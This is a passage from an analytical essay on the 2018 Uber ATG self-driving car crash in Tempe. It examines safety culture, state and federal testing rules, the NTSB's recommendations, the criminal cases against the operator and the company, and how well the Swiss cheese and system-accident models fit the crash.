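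One death at one company is weak evidence that poor safety culture was the cause, especially when investigators knew the outcome before they started looking. Comparing ATG with developers that had similar habits but no deaths would provide better evidence. There may have been several such developers, since Sumwalt told the Senate that the board remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests. If their cultures were as weak as ATG's, culture may have raised the risk of a death without explaining why it happened at ATG rather than at another company.

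It is also unclear whether the culture or the practices come first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018), LeClairRyan's review quoted Reason, who wrote that a safety culture emerges gradually from "practical and down-to-earth measures" rather than appearing ready-made after a disaster. On this view, ATG had a weak culture partly because it lacked the routines of an SMS, and the way to improve the culture was to introduce them. But managers who do not care about safety may let the routines lapse, as ATG did with its drug tests. Culture and practices probably influence each other, so it is hard to call culture the underlying cause.

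A more concrete approach is to check who is responsible for what. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, propose a method for mapping the duties of everyone involved in a safety-critical AI system. It builds on statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". Before any accident, reviewers can look for duties that nobody has, that several people have, or that nobody has communicated. At ATG, they could have asked whose safety approval was needed for the move to a single operator, and how often each supervisor had to review video.

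This approach would not catch everything, because people do not always do what their job descriptions require. ATG's supervisors could review the videos but seldom did, and ATG carried out none of the required pre-employment drug tests after May 2017. Much of what people mean by safety culture is this gap between rules and practice. A company can measure it by tracking how many required drug tests took place, how many hours of video supervisors watched and how long it took to start investigating incidents.

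An inspector who visited ATG in early March 2018 could therefore have found most of the organizational weaknesses that the NTSB later described. It would have been easy to establish that ATG had no safety plan and had let its drug testing lapse, and a few hours of cabin video might have shown operators using their phones. It would have been much harder to discover that the software discarded its record of a pedestrian's movements whenever it reclassified her.

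## What did the law require before the crash, and whom did it hold responsible afterwards?

No inspector made such a visit, because no federal or Arizona rule required one. ATG did not need permission to test in Tempe with an operator aboard, and switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking broke no vehicle safety standard. The NTSB later asked the federal and Arizona governments to review such tests in advance, but neither has done so to the NTSB's satisfaction. The operator was the only person convicted over the death.

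### The rules in March 2018

NHTSA's safety standards set minimum requirements for new vehicles. None of them covered automatic emergency braking or automated driving at the time, so the modified Volvo still met every standard that applied to it. The agency relied on guidance for automated cars. In its first policy, in September 2016, it proposed that developers send it reports assessing their own safety, and said this might later become compulsory. Its second policy, a year later, listed 12 areas for the reports to cover, including how a car detects objects, records data and communicates with its operator.

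Developers did not have to follow any of this guidance. NHTSA did not approve the reports or publish any evaluation of them, and the NTSB found that the guidance contained little about how to achieve its goals. Monitoring the driver's attention was the problem that mattered most in Tempe, but the policy only encouraged companies "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to do so. By November 2019, 16 developers had submitted a report, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. ATG published its first report more than seven months after the crash.

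Industry guidance was also voluntary. In 2015 the engineering association SAE issued guidelines for testing prototype automated cars on public roads, which covered training and overseeing operators and moving to harder routes in stages.

Arizona had two executive orders on self-driving cars. The first, from August 2015, allowed tests as long as someone, in the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. It did not instruct the state's transportation department to require applications. The governor issued the second on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It also required developers of cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, that they could reach a reasonably safe state after a failure, and that they met the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The department had no process for checking these statements.

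A developer with a person in the car had to obey ordinary traffic and vehicle laws but did not have to submit anything, so ATG never did. Under the order, an operator in effect took the place of the written statement. Like ATG, Arizona assumed that a person in the driving seat would be watching the road, and it was even less able to check.

Eight days after the crash, the governor ordered ATG's testing suspended. Arizona did not change its testing rules, and when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, other developers could still test in the state as ATG had.

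### What California and Pennsylvania required

California had required permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without one. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them. Pennsylvania, where ATG also tested, had no guidance for such tests until July 2018, after the crash. Officials told the NTSB that the crash and ATG's methods had significantly influenced the guidance.

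The table compares the rules for tests with an operator in the car, as the NTSB described them in 2019.

| | Arizona | California | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| State approval before testing | Not required | Required | Voluntary, but all six developers testing there obtained it |
| Earlier testing | No requirement | In controlled conditions | In simulation and on a closed course |
| Operator training | No requirement | Specialized training | A plan covering driving, hazard detection and the ADS |
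| Operator attention | No requirement | Must control the car or actively monitor it | The same, plus measures against fatigue and inattention |
| Number of operators | No requirement | No stated minimum above one | Above 25 mph, two, or one with enhanced training |

California's permit conditions might not have changed much in Tempe. ATG already trained its operators and told them to monitor the car, and a condition that only repeats a company's own rule does not make anyone check that operators follow it. Pennsylvania's guidance is more relevant because it specifically covers inattention and recommends extra precautions when a lone operator tests at higher speeds. Even under that guidance, ATG could have kept its single operator by offering more training.

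Reviewers can also expose weaknesses by asking questions. Pennsylvania did not immediately approve any of its six applicants and required all of them to supply more documents or explanations. So officials read the applications critically, but they might not have discovered how rarely ATG's supervisors watched the cabin video. The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether such state rules make tests safer.

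If an official had approved ATG's plan before ATG dropped the second operator, the approval would have covered a safer arrangement than the one in use when Herzberg died. A permit would have helped only if ATG had also needed approval for later changes, or if the state had reviewed the program regularly.

### The argument for a light touch

Three months after the NTSB sent its recommendations, NHTSA (2020) replied in a letter to Sumwalt that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate their self-assessments from a safety perspective. Until one emerged, it considered voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider the recommendations when there was greater understanding and agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

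The argument has some force, because a regulator that cannot tell good perception software from bad may approve bad software, which could falsely reassure the public. The NTSB itself recognized that a standard test of perception would be difficult to devise.

Badly chosen rules can also do harm. California requires developers to report each year how often the operator or the system itself disengages the ADS. The NTSB cites a 2019 paper by Koopman and Osyk that criticized this rule for its unintended effects. A developer can improve its figures by letting the software keep driving in situations it handles poorly, while a more cautious developer that disengages early will look worse.

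Some in the industry wanted oversight that let them choose their own methods. Gretchen Effgen, an executive at the self-driving venture Hyundai-Aptiv, said in FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* that regulators should balance oversight with innovation and not go "so far as to dictate an outcome".

These points are stronger objections to detailed technical standards than to the NTSB's proposal. The NTSB wanted developers to submit a safety plan and officials to check whether its safeguards were adequate. Officials don't need a test of the car's perception to ask whether an operator works alone, who reviews the video, or what will stop the car if she looks away. Developers would still decide how to address each question. NHTSA was also waiting for developers to agree with one another, which gave them considerable influence over the timetable.

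NHTSA took a similar view of driver-assistance systems, which help a driver who remains in charge. Sumwalt told the Senate that the agency had declined to verify in advance that manufacturers restricted such systems to suitable roads. It preferred to use its powers over defective vehicles if a pattern of failures appeared. He called this reactive approach misguided. Waiting for a pattern is reasonable for a fault that shows up in many minor incidents, but it offers little protection against a rare failure whose first clear sign is a death.

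The NTSB's criticism became sharper over time. In a letter about automated trucks, the NTSB (2023) wrote that NHTSA, by neither requiring nor evaluating the reports, "is failing to provide the safeguards necessary" to keep the risk of testing minimal.

The later safety record of robotaxis in Phoenix, whose metropolitan area includes Tempe, is weak evidence for Arizona's rules in 2018. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, describes a new study in which robotaxis' safety advantage over human drivers was widest in Phoenix. But Waymo, which runs many of these cars, also operates in California under a permit system, and cities differ in their streets, traffic and weather. The figures also describe mature services, not early prototypes that depend on a supervisor.

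### What became of the six recommendations

The NTSB's web page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, still listed four of the six recommendations as open.

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an ADS on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate those reports continually, including how developers monitor operators | Open, unacceptable response |
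| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting permits | Open, awaiting response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both of the measures proposed for Arizona | Closed in December 2020, acceptable action |
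| ATG | Complete its safety management system | Closed, exceeds recommended action |

The two NTSB recommendations that succeeded were the easiest to carry out. The motor vehicle administrators' association only had to inform and encourage the states, so it could do everything the NTSB asked without any state changing its rules. ATG had already begun building its SMS when the NTSB told it to finish.

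The closing date of ATG's recommendation is unclear. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives 26 April 2024, but Aurora (2021), in an interview with Sumwalt published in June of that year, described the recommendation as recently closed. The 2024 date is therefore probably a mistake or the date of a later administrative step.

Sumwalt told Aurora that only five other highway recommendations had received this rating since 2010, and he credited ATG with setting up an SMS and promoting the idea to the rest of the industry. This is a significant point in ATG's favor, though it comes from an interview on the website of Aurora, which had just bought ATG. The rating is also hard to reconcile with ATG's own forecast in 2019 that the SMS would take until 2024 to complete. ATG may have worked faster than it expected, or the NTSB may have given it credit for its plans as well as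 its progress.

Arizona's status had not changed since at least March 2023, when the NTSB's letter about trucks listed it in the same words. The state had apparently still not formally replied more than six years after the NTSB wrote to it.

### The rules for road tests now

Since the crash, a federal order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a June 2026 report about an SUV that ran into the back of a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Tempe. Although the automated car was standing still, Waymo had to report the crash because an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital.

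A similar order in 2017 would probably have given NHTSA a record of at least some of ATG's 37 earlier incidents, but NHTSA would not have learned from it that operators now worked alone or that supervisors rarely watched the video. Crash reports are filed after something has gone wrong, and the NTSB wanted a review before testing began. On its April 2026 page, the NTSB says there are still no federal requirements for managing safety risk when testing automated vehicles on public roads. It also says that the voluntary reports have "very limited benefit" and that many lack meaningful safety or technical information.

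A developer that modifies an ordinary car, as ATG did, typically needs no federal exemption. It may need state approval, depending on where it tests. Some states require developers to manage risk in specific ways before they start testing, but many still do not.

Arizona has since replaced its executive orders with a more detailed law. According to BTW Media, the law covers notification, certification, enforcement and interactions with police, but still relies substantially on companies' own assurances. The NTSB, in its two recommendations to the state, instead asked that an expert review the plan and have the power to reject it. In 2022, Pennsylvania went beyond its 2018 guidance by passing a law that requires companies to get a state certificate to operate highly automated vehicles.

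### The settlement and the criminal cases

Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. The company had good reason to settle, because under civil law an employer is generally liable for harm its employees negligently cause in the course of their work. The family would not have had to prove that ATG managed its tests badly, since the operator's inattention could have been enough to make Uber pay. The settlement also meant that no court examined the software, the brakes or the decision to use one operator.

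Criminal law does not normally hold an employer responsible in this way, and prosecutors considered the company and the operator separately. Tempe is in Maricopa County, but prosecutors in neighboring Yavapai County took the case because of a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019, after what they called a very thorough review of the evidence presented to them, they concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports.

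That evidence cannot have included the NTSB's final report, the fullest account of the company's conduct, which appeared eight months after prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The report contained the board's findings on safety culture, the neglected videos and the combined effect of ATG's technical choices. The prosecutors may have known many of the facts from the police investigation, and the later findings might not have changed their minds.

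In 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, a felony. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) describes the arguments at the hearing. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said that Uber should share the blame. He argued that a crash was inevitable because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

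Morrison's claim is too strong if it means that a death was certain, but fair if it means that some lone operator would eventually look away at the wrong moment. Brady's reply omits the operator's other tasks, though none of them explains her last glance down unless she was indeed reading work messages.

Vasquez was first charged with negligent homicide, which means causing a death through criminal negligence. She was convicted instead of endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so her conviction is not a ruling that she killed Herzberg. No trial determined whether her distraction, the company's decisions or both legally caused the death.

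The court left the offence "undesignated", which means it counts as a felony but can become a misdemeanor if she completes her probation. Her three-year term was due to end in July 2026.

### Was she a "moral crumple zone"?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for the behavior of an automated system that the operator had only limited control over. The name comes from the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident, which was also Perrow's starting point, and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled pilots lost control of a plane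 they had mostly been supervising. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on the pilots' mistakes.

In the last few seconds before the crash, Vasquez had more control than anyone else. The brake and the wheel worked, the road was clear, and she did not face a confusing set of alarms as the operators at Three Mile Island did. She also broke a rule she knew, and she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. Tempe therefore does not fit the moral crumple zone as people sometimes summarize it, with blame falling on the human who had the least control.

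*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly in such a situation. An attentive operator would have had almost three seconds to react, so only one who had been looking down would have had to do so instantly.

The article also classifies the car as Level 3 on SAE's 0-to-5 scale of automation, at which a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. The NTSB, however, described ATG's system as a prototype intended for Level 4, at which the car needs no human backup within its operating area. A prototype does not yet have the abilities its designers intend, so the level is little guide to what the person testing it must do. Vasquez's duty came from ATG's procedures, which required her to watch the road constantly. If she had only had to be ready to respond to prompts, she would have had a strong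 defence, because the system did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

Elish's idea fits better when applied to the days and months before the crash. Vasquez made none of the decisions that left safety depending on her attention, and the people who made them knew more about the risks than she did. Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports (2019) said that without effective driver monitoring, "any human in the car is being set up to ...". ATG had a camera pointed at her but did not use it to keep her attentive.

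The legal outcome also resembles a crumple zone. Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, but cleared the company and charged none of its managers. She did not bear all the consequences, however. Uber paid a settlement, lost its permission to test in Arizona and received severe public criticism from the NTSB. The plea bargain also reduced the charge against her, and the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said the sentence reflected mitigating as well as aggravating factors.

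A clearer example would be an operator who was watching the road, saw Herzberg, waited a moment for the car to brake and then acted too late. Charging that person would have meant punishing someone for a failure that the design made likely. Vasquez's conduct gave prosecutors a much better case. The strongest complaint about the outcome is therefore that nobody tested Uber's responsibility in court, rather than that a court held Vasquez responsible. A case against Uber would not have required prosecutors to excuse her, because one defendant's guilt need not reduce another's.

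### How criminal liability could reach a developer

Arizona's statute on the criminal liability of enterprises gives prosecutors two main ways to charge a company with a felony.

The first applies when directors or a senior manager carried out, authorized or "recklessly tolerated" the criminal conduct on the company's behalf. To tolerate something recklessly, a manager must know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregard it. Prosecutors could have used as evidence Miller's email to the head of ATG and the fact that ATG kept half of the operators it caught breaking its phone rules.

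The defence would have had good answers. ATG banned the conduct in question and dismissed the other half. The published contents of Miller's email contain no warning about phones or pedestrians. Prosecutors would have had to show that a particular senior manager understood how dangerous the arrangement was. ATG's failure to assess the combined risk would have made this harder, because a company that does not assess a risk leaves less evidence that its managers knew about it.

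Uber could also have argued that Vasquez's distraction, not its own conduct, caused the death, but Arizona law weakens this defence. In Arizona, a later act by someone else breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable and extraordinary. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so it would be difficult to describe Vasquez's distraction as extraordinary.

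The second way applies when the offence is a failure to carry out a specific legal duty. It would cover a company that ignored a legal requirement to monitor its operators or to keep a working backup brake. But Arizona had imposed no such duty on developers who tested with a person aboard, so ATG had none to breach. If the state had required the kind of plan that the NTSB later recommended, officials could have questioned ATG's safeguards before the crash, and prosecutors would have had a written standard for judging the company afterwards.

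## Does the crash fit the model of stacked latent conditions?

A state review would have been the outermost of several defences between ATG's test car and Herzberg. In Reason's model, an accident happens when holes in the defences line up, and many of those holes are latent conditions that somebody could have found beforehand. The Tempe crash fits this description well. It fits least well with the model's picture of defences as separate slices, because several of ATG's defences relied on the same person.

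In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) interprets each failed defence in Reason's model as a "but-for" cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without that failure. He was writing for a volume in Reason's honour, so he is not a neutral judge. On his reading, we can check the fit by asking whether restoring any one defence in Tempe, with everything else as it was that night, would probably have prevented the crash or made the impact slower.

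The evidence for the answers varies in quality. A track test uses a real car but not the real scene. A simulation depends on its assumptions, and here the companies ran the simulations themselves. A calculation from recorded speeds and distances is fairly reliable for braking but less so for human reactions. Inference about what people would have done is the weakest evidence.

| Defence | Weakness | Who created it, and when | Knowable beforehand? | Effect of restoring it alone | Evidence |
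|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path prediction | Erased an object's history when its label changed; gave pedestrians no crossing goal away from crosswalks | ATG's developers; date unpublished | Partly: ATG knew about jaywalkers, but the rules' combined effect was hard to see | Probably prevents the crash | Calculation; simulation by ATG |
| ATG's automatic braking | One-second delay, low limits, no hard braking merely to slow an impact | ATG's developers; date unpublished | Yes: ATG chose this design | Impact at about 17 to 35 mph instead of 39 | Calculation |
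| Volvo's AEB | Off whenever the ADS was driving | ATG, with Volvo's help; date unpublished | Yes: ATG chose this design | Probably prevents the crash; very probably slows the impact | Track test; simulation by Volvo |
| Second operator | No colleague in the car | ATG's managers; September and October 2017 | Yes | Possibly prevents the crash | Inference |
| Monitoring of operators | Supervisors rarely watched the video; no live alert | ATG's managers; before March 2018 | Yes: ATG had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules | Possibly prevents the crash | Inference; calculation for a live alert |
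| Company risk assessment | Nobody assessed the combined risk | ATG's executives; perhaps since its founding in 2015 | Yes | Helps only by changing another defence | Inference |
| State oversight | No review of tests with an operator aboard | Arizona's governor; August 2015, renewed March 2018 | Yes: California already required permits | Doubtful | Inference |

The table leaves out Vasquez because her looking down was the active failure. The seven weaknesses it lists were all in place before she started her shift.

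### Restoring one defence at a time

Volvo's AEB passes the test most convincingly. It did not depend on any other defence, and the evidence for it includes a simulation and a track test with a real car.

Better path prediction alone would probably also have been enough. If the ADS had recognized the conflict 3.9 seconds before impact, the car would have had ample room to stop within ATG's ordinary braking limits, so its restrictive braking rules would not have applied. This calculation isolates the effect of better prediction, which ATG's simulation could not do, but it assumes that the ADS would have relied on the path it extrapolated.

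ATG's automatic braking is harder to judge. Hopkins writes that the accident would not have occurred if any one barrier had "worked as intended", but this barrier did work as ATG intended. The design itself was at fault, so whether better braking would have prevented the crash depends on which design one assumes instead. Under the rules that ATG had adopted by December 2018, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, at about 23 mph, though she might well have survived. The braking rules may therefore be a but-for cause of her death but not of the crash.

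A second operator in the passenger seat could not have braked, only warned the driver. If the second operator had been watching the road when the car entered the straight, they would have had the same 2.8 seconds as an attentive driver. In that time, they would have had to notice Herzberg, realize that the car was not slowing for her and shout, and the driver would have had to look up and brake. A shout after 1.5 seconds would have left the driver 1.3 seconds, which might have been just enough. A second operator might have helped more as a reminder of the driver's duties, but the crash data cannot confirm that.

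Monitoring by supervisors depends on similar guesses, about how quickly a live alert would have sounded and how Vasquez had behaved on earlier drives.

The model's history explains why a company risk assessment or a state review belongs in the stack, even though neither can stop a car. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) recount in *Good and bad reasons* that Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched the first version on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall drew overlapping planes, based on the nuclear industry's practice of placing several protections one behind another, and Reason added the holes. The planes ran from senior decision makers through line management and working conditions to the work itself and its defences. A weakness at the management end causes harm by creating or enlarging holes in later planes.

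If every other defence stayed as it was, restoring the risk assessment would therefore have achieved nothing. It could have saved Herzberg only by leading ATG to fix another defence, such as Volvo's automatic braking. A review by Arizona would have worked even less directly. An official would have had to ask the right question, ATG would have had to change its tests in response, and the change would have had to work on the night. If each step had an even chance, a review would have prevented the crash about one time in eight. The even chances are invented, but they show how quickly confidence in the outcome falls with each added step.

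### The case for the fit

Most of the seven weaknesses were deliberate decisions by designers and managers, as Reason's theory would predict. Several were also defensible, including the shutdown of Volvo's brakes and the one-second delay. Reason adopted the term "latent conditions" for cases like these, a change that Larouzee and Le Coze trace to Wreathall's advice.

Reason also proposed that the higher people stand in an organization, the more latent conditions they can create. In Tempe, one distracted operator endangered the people around one car. The managers who abolished the second operator's position removed a lookout from each of the 40 cars in the fleet there, and the developers' braking rules applied to every car running that software.

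The Tempe crash also involved both kinds of latent condition that Reason described, those that make errors more likely and those that leave gaps in the defences. The lack of supervision probably made Vasquez's error more likely, while the shutdown of Volvo's automatic braking left a gap however carefully Vasquez watched the road. Hopkins cites the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as pure examples of such gaps, since no unsafe act by either crew contributed.

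The NTSB's analysis was similar, though its list of references does not include Reason. It said that shutting down Volvo's system and removing the second operator each took away a layer of "safety redundancy", and that restoring Volvo's system after the crash added one. When Sumwalt testified to the Senate, he used the shutdown as his example of ATG's inadequate safety culture, attributing a technical gap to the organization. This agreement is only modest support for the model. The language of layers is common in safety work, and the investigators may have looked for layers because they had learned to.

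The NTSB had also published a relevant warning before the Tempe crash. In May 2016, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a truck near Williston, Florida. The NTSB found that the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause. In 2017, the year ATG moved to one operator, it asked six makers of cars with driver-assistance systems to find better ways to detect when a driver was not engaged and alert the driver. It did not send this advice to ATG, but any developer that left one person to supervise a car could have seen that it applied.

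Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the board's report. He refused to call it an accident because he reserved that word for events nobody can foresee.

"Avoidable" is well supported, because re-enabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking or improving the path prediction would probably have prevented the crash. "Predictable" fits the general danger better than the way this software failed. Landsberg himself wrote that bugs buried deep in a system can be extremely hard to eliminate, and he began his comparison of Volvo's system and ATG's with "in hindsight".

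### Defences that relied on the same person

Layers of defence are most valuable when they fail independently. If two layers each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail together only 1 percent of the time. If the same circumstances weaken both, they fail together more often.

The second operator is a useful illustration. Vasquez looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Suppose that two operators each looked away that often. The chance that both are looking away at a given moment is:

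p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of time each operator looks away, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between one operator looking away and the other doing so. It is 0 if they look away independently and 1 if they always look away together. By chance alone, both would be looking away p² of the time. A positive correlation adds ρp(1 − p) to that share, up to a maximum of p(1 − p) when ρ is 1.

If the operators are independent:

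0.34² ≈ 0.12, or 12 percent

With a correlation of 0.5:

0.34² + (0.5 × 0.34 × 0.66) ≈ 0.23, or 23 percent

The correlation nearly doubles the time during which nobody is watching. The second operator matters when the driver is looking away. At those moments, the second operator would also be looking away 34 percent of the time if the two were independent, but 67 percent of the time with the correlation.

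The 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody has measured this correlation in test cars. A positive value is plausible because both operators would share a quiet road, a long shift and trust in the car. They might also look at the tablet together after an unusual event. But they could agree to take turns watching, which would make the correlation negative.

The 34 percent is also uncertain because it comes from one drive by one person who was alone. A colleague's presence would probably have lowered it. If each operator looked away only 10 percent of the time, both would be looking away at once 5.5 percent of the time, even if their lapses had a correlation of 0.5. A colleague could therefore help more by making the operator more attentive than by watching the road as well.

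Other defences in Tempe depended on one another by design. ATG could withhold hard braking because it expected the operator to take over. Arizona asked for no written assurances if somebody was in the car. ATG's supervisors relied largely on operators to report each other, but ATG then had operators work alone. When Vasquez looked down, nobody was watching the road, and the weak braking lost the backup that was supposed to make it acceptable. The NTSB wrote that the effect of removing one layer depends on the existence and capability of the others.

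Hopkins accepts that barriers are often not fully independent but says that "this is not the fault of the model". He argues that major accidents seldom come from an extremely unlikely coincidence of failures, and that they happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing. This describes Tempe well, since Volvo's automatic braking and the second operator were absent on every lap, so those two layers could fail without a rare coincidence.

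His concession makes it harder to answer one of Reason's critics. Nancy Leveson, one of the MIT engineers who thought Perrow too pessimistic, has called the Swiss cheese model a reinvention of an older theory in which each cause triggers the next, like falling dominoes. Hopkins replies that one domino knocks over the next, whereas in Reason's model the next defence normally holds. But he adds in a footnote that barriers sometimes depend on each other so heavily that when one fails, the rest fail too, and he cites his own study of the Gulf of Mexico blowout.

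The Tempe crash falls between the two pictures. As far as anyone has shown, losing one defence did not cause ATG to abandon the others, but each loss made the next more dangerous. Someone applying Reason's model can account for this, but has to work out the dependence separately because the slices and holes do not represent it.

### How much of this is hindsight?

Almost any earlier decision can look like a latent condition once investigators know the outcome. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason observed early on that deeper investigations concentrate more on latent factors. A long list of these factors may therefore reflect the investigators' effort as much as the state of the company.

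An investigator could make the list much longer by giving other details in the NTSB report their own slices. One of the six street lamps near the crash site was out. Herzberg's bicycle had no side reflectors, which federal rules require on new bicycles. The brick pattern on the median looked like a path, and the city later replaced it with rocks and added more signs.

Hopkins agrees that every accident has an infinite number of but-for causes, including an injured worker's having come to work that day. He recommends concentrating on causes that somebody could control. This rule is useful but still includes too many causes. The city controlled the bricks, the lamps and the signs, and the four signs already on the median suggest that it knew people might cross there.

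The counterfactual test removes more conditions from the list. The broken lamp was 158 feet beyond the crash site, and investigators found the lighting sufficient without it. They could not determine how Herzberg had reached the median, so nobody can tell whether rocks would have kept her off the road. Arizona's lack of a review was a serious gap in public protection, but its connection with this death is speculative, so the case for including it in the stack is also weak.

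The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects to retrospective analysis more generally, partly because it invites hindsight bias. Hopkins replies that the danger lies in using such analysis to assign blame, and that hindsight is a virtue when the aim is to prevent the next accident. This reply is persuasive for deciding what to repair. ATG could learn from the crash that it should turn Volvo's automatic braking back on, whether or not it could have foreseen the crash.

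This argument is less persuasive about what was knowable beforehand. Deciding what competent people should have noticed at the time is very close to judging negligence in court, where Hopkins thinks hindsight bias is most acute. The safest evidence therefore dates from before 18 March 2018 and pointed to the weakness without the crash to explain it. For the monitoring of operators, that evidence is the 18 violations. For the braking rules and Volvo's AEB, it is ATG's own design choices. For path prediction, there was ATG's training on jaywalkers, but nothing in the published record shows that anyone had noticed what happened when the labels kept changing.

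Reason later warned that the search for distant causes may have gone too far. Such conditions are often beyond a manager's control, and they also exist in organizations that have no accident, so they do little to distinguish a dangerous day from an ordinary one. In Tempe, other drives ended safely with the same missing second operator, disabled automatic emergency braking and absent state review. This night differed because a person was crossing the road, the software kept changing its classification of her, and the operator was looking down.

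This is a strong objection to treating latent conditions as a full explanation of why the crash happened when it did, but a weaker objection to repairing them, because if a condition was present on every safe drive, ATG could have found it on any of those drives.

### What a list of holes leaves out

The crash depended on order and timing, but the order of the table's seven rows has no meaning. ATG's emergency braking rules applied only because the changing labels had delayed recognition of the danger. If the system had recognized the danger about a second earlier, ATG's limits would have allowed just enough braking to avoid the collision, and the one-second delay would not have applied.

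Reason's diagram shows holes lining up, but not how one hole makes another larger. Some repairs don't require knowing this. ATG could have restored Volvo's automatic emergency braking without understanding its own software's labels, and that would probably have been enough. But the interactions between holes matter a great deal when a company has to decide which repair to make first. Removing only the one-second delay, which looks like one of the worst holes, would have left the car hitting Herzberg at almost the same speed.

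## Was it a system accident of perception, software and human monitoring?

ATG's weaknesses made one another worse, and Perrow built his theory around such interactions. He defines a system accident as one in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. The people in charge must also be unable to understand the interaction in time, and the system must have too little slack for anyone to stop it from spreading. ATG's prediction software comes close to meeting this definition, but the crash as a whole does not, mainly because nobody had to understand the software to stop the car.

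### What counts as a failure

The ADS reported no fault during the trip, but Vasquez's inattention was not the only failure in Perrow's broad sense of the word. Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow concentrated on failures, although accidents can also happen when parts that work as designed interact unsafely. However, *Accidents, Normal* counts faulty designs and procedures as failures, as well as problems with equipment and operators. By that standard, the rules for predicting Herzberg's path, the rules for emergency braking and ATG's supervision also failed.

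The count also depends on how one divides the system. If path prediction is a single part, that part failed and the late braking followed from it, which sounds like a component failure accident. If each rule is a separate part, every part worked and the combination caused the trouble. The accident analyst Ladkin notes that the division of a system into components "is not a given". Another essay, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, adds that the interface between two parts can count as a part. Because counting parts cannot settle the classification, it is more useful to ask whether anyone anticipated how the failures would affect each other.

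### The case for a system accident

*Accidents, Normal* lists the features of a complex system, and ATG's car had several. One is a common-mode connection, in which a single part serves several functions, so one fault can affect them all. The ADS used the same perception to predict paths and to decide when to brake hard, so its errors in perceiving Herzberg weakened both. Complex systems also have controls that can interfere with one another, as ATG's and Volvo's braking systems could.

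Operators of complex systems also often have to rely on indirect information. The NTSB describes a tablet that showed the route and the car's movement, but mentions no display of how the ADS classified objects around the car. If there was no such display, an operator could not have seen that the software was repeatedly relabeling the person ahead.

An unanticipated interaction is most plausible within the software. Each rule for tracking and prediction was defensible alone, but together they hid the fact that Herzberg was walking across the road. Reviewing the rules one at a time would not have revealed this, and reviewing every combination would have been impractical. A program with 100 rules, for example, contains this many groups of three:

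(100 × 99 × 98) ÷ 6 = 161,700

Earlier successes may also have hidden the problem. The software could predict a midblock crossing as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, so it probably handled many jaywalkers correctly. The NTSB is inconsistent about how often operators met jaywalkers, writing "routinely" in one place and "occasionally" in another. Either way, each uneventful encounter gave operators and engineers more reason to trust the software, even though it could still misjudge a person crossing the road.

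Human monitoring adds another interaction. The NTSB cites research from 1982 which found that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when those failures are rare. Better software can therefore leave more failures uncaught. Suppose that the software needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles, or 100 times in 100,000 miles, and that the operator misses 5 percent of those occasions:

100 × 0.05 = 5 uncaught failures

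Now suppose that the software improves fivefold, so that it needs rescuing only 20 times, but the operator starts to miss 34 percent of those occasions. That is the share of the time that Vasquez spent looking down:

20 × 0.34 = 6.8 uncaught failures

The failure rates are invented, and someone looking down may still look up in time. But if attention fades this much, an engineer who measures only the software will see a large improvement while the tests become more dangerous.

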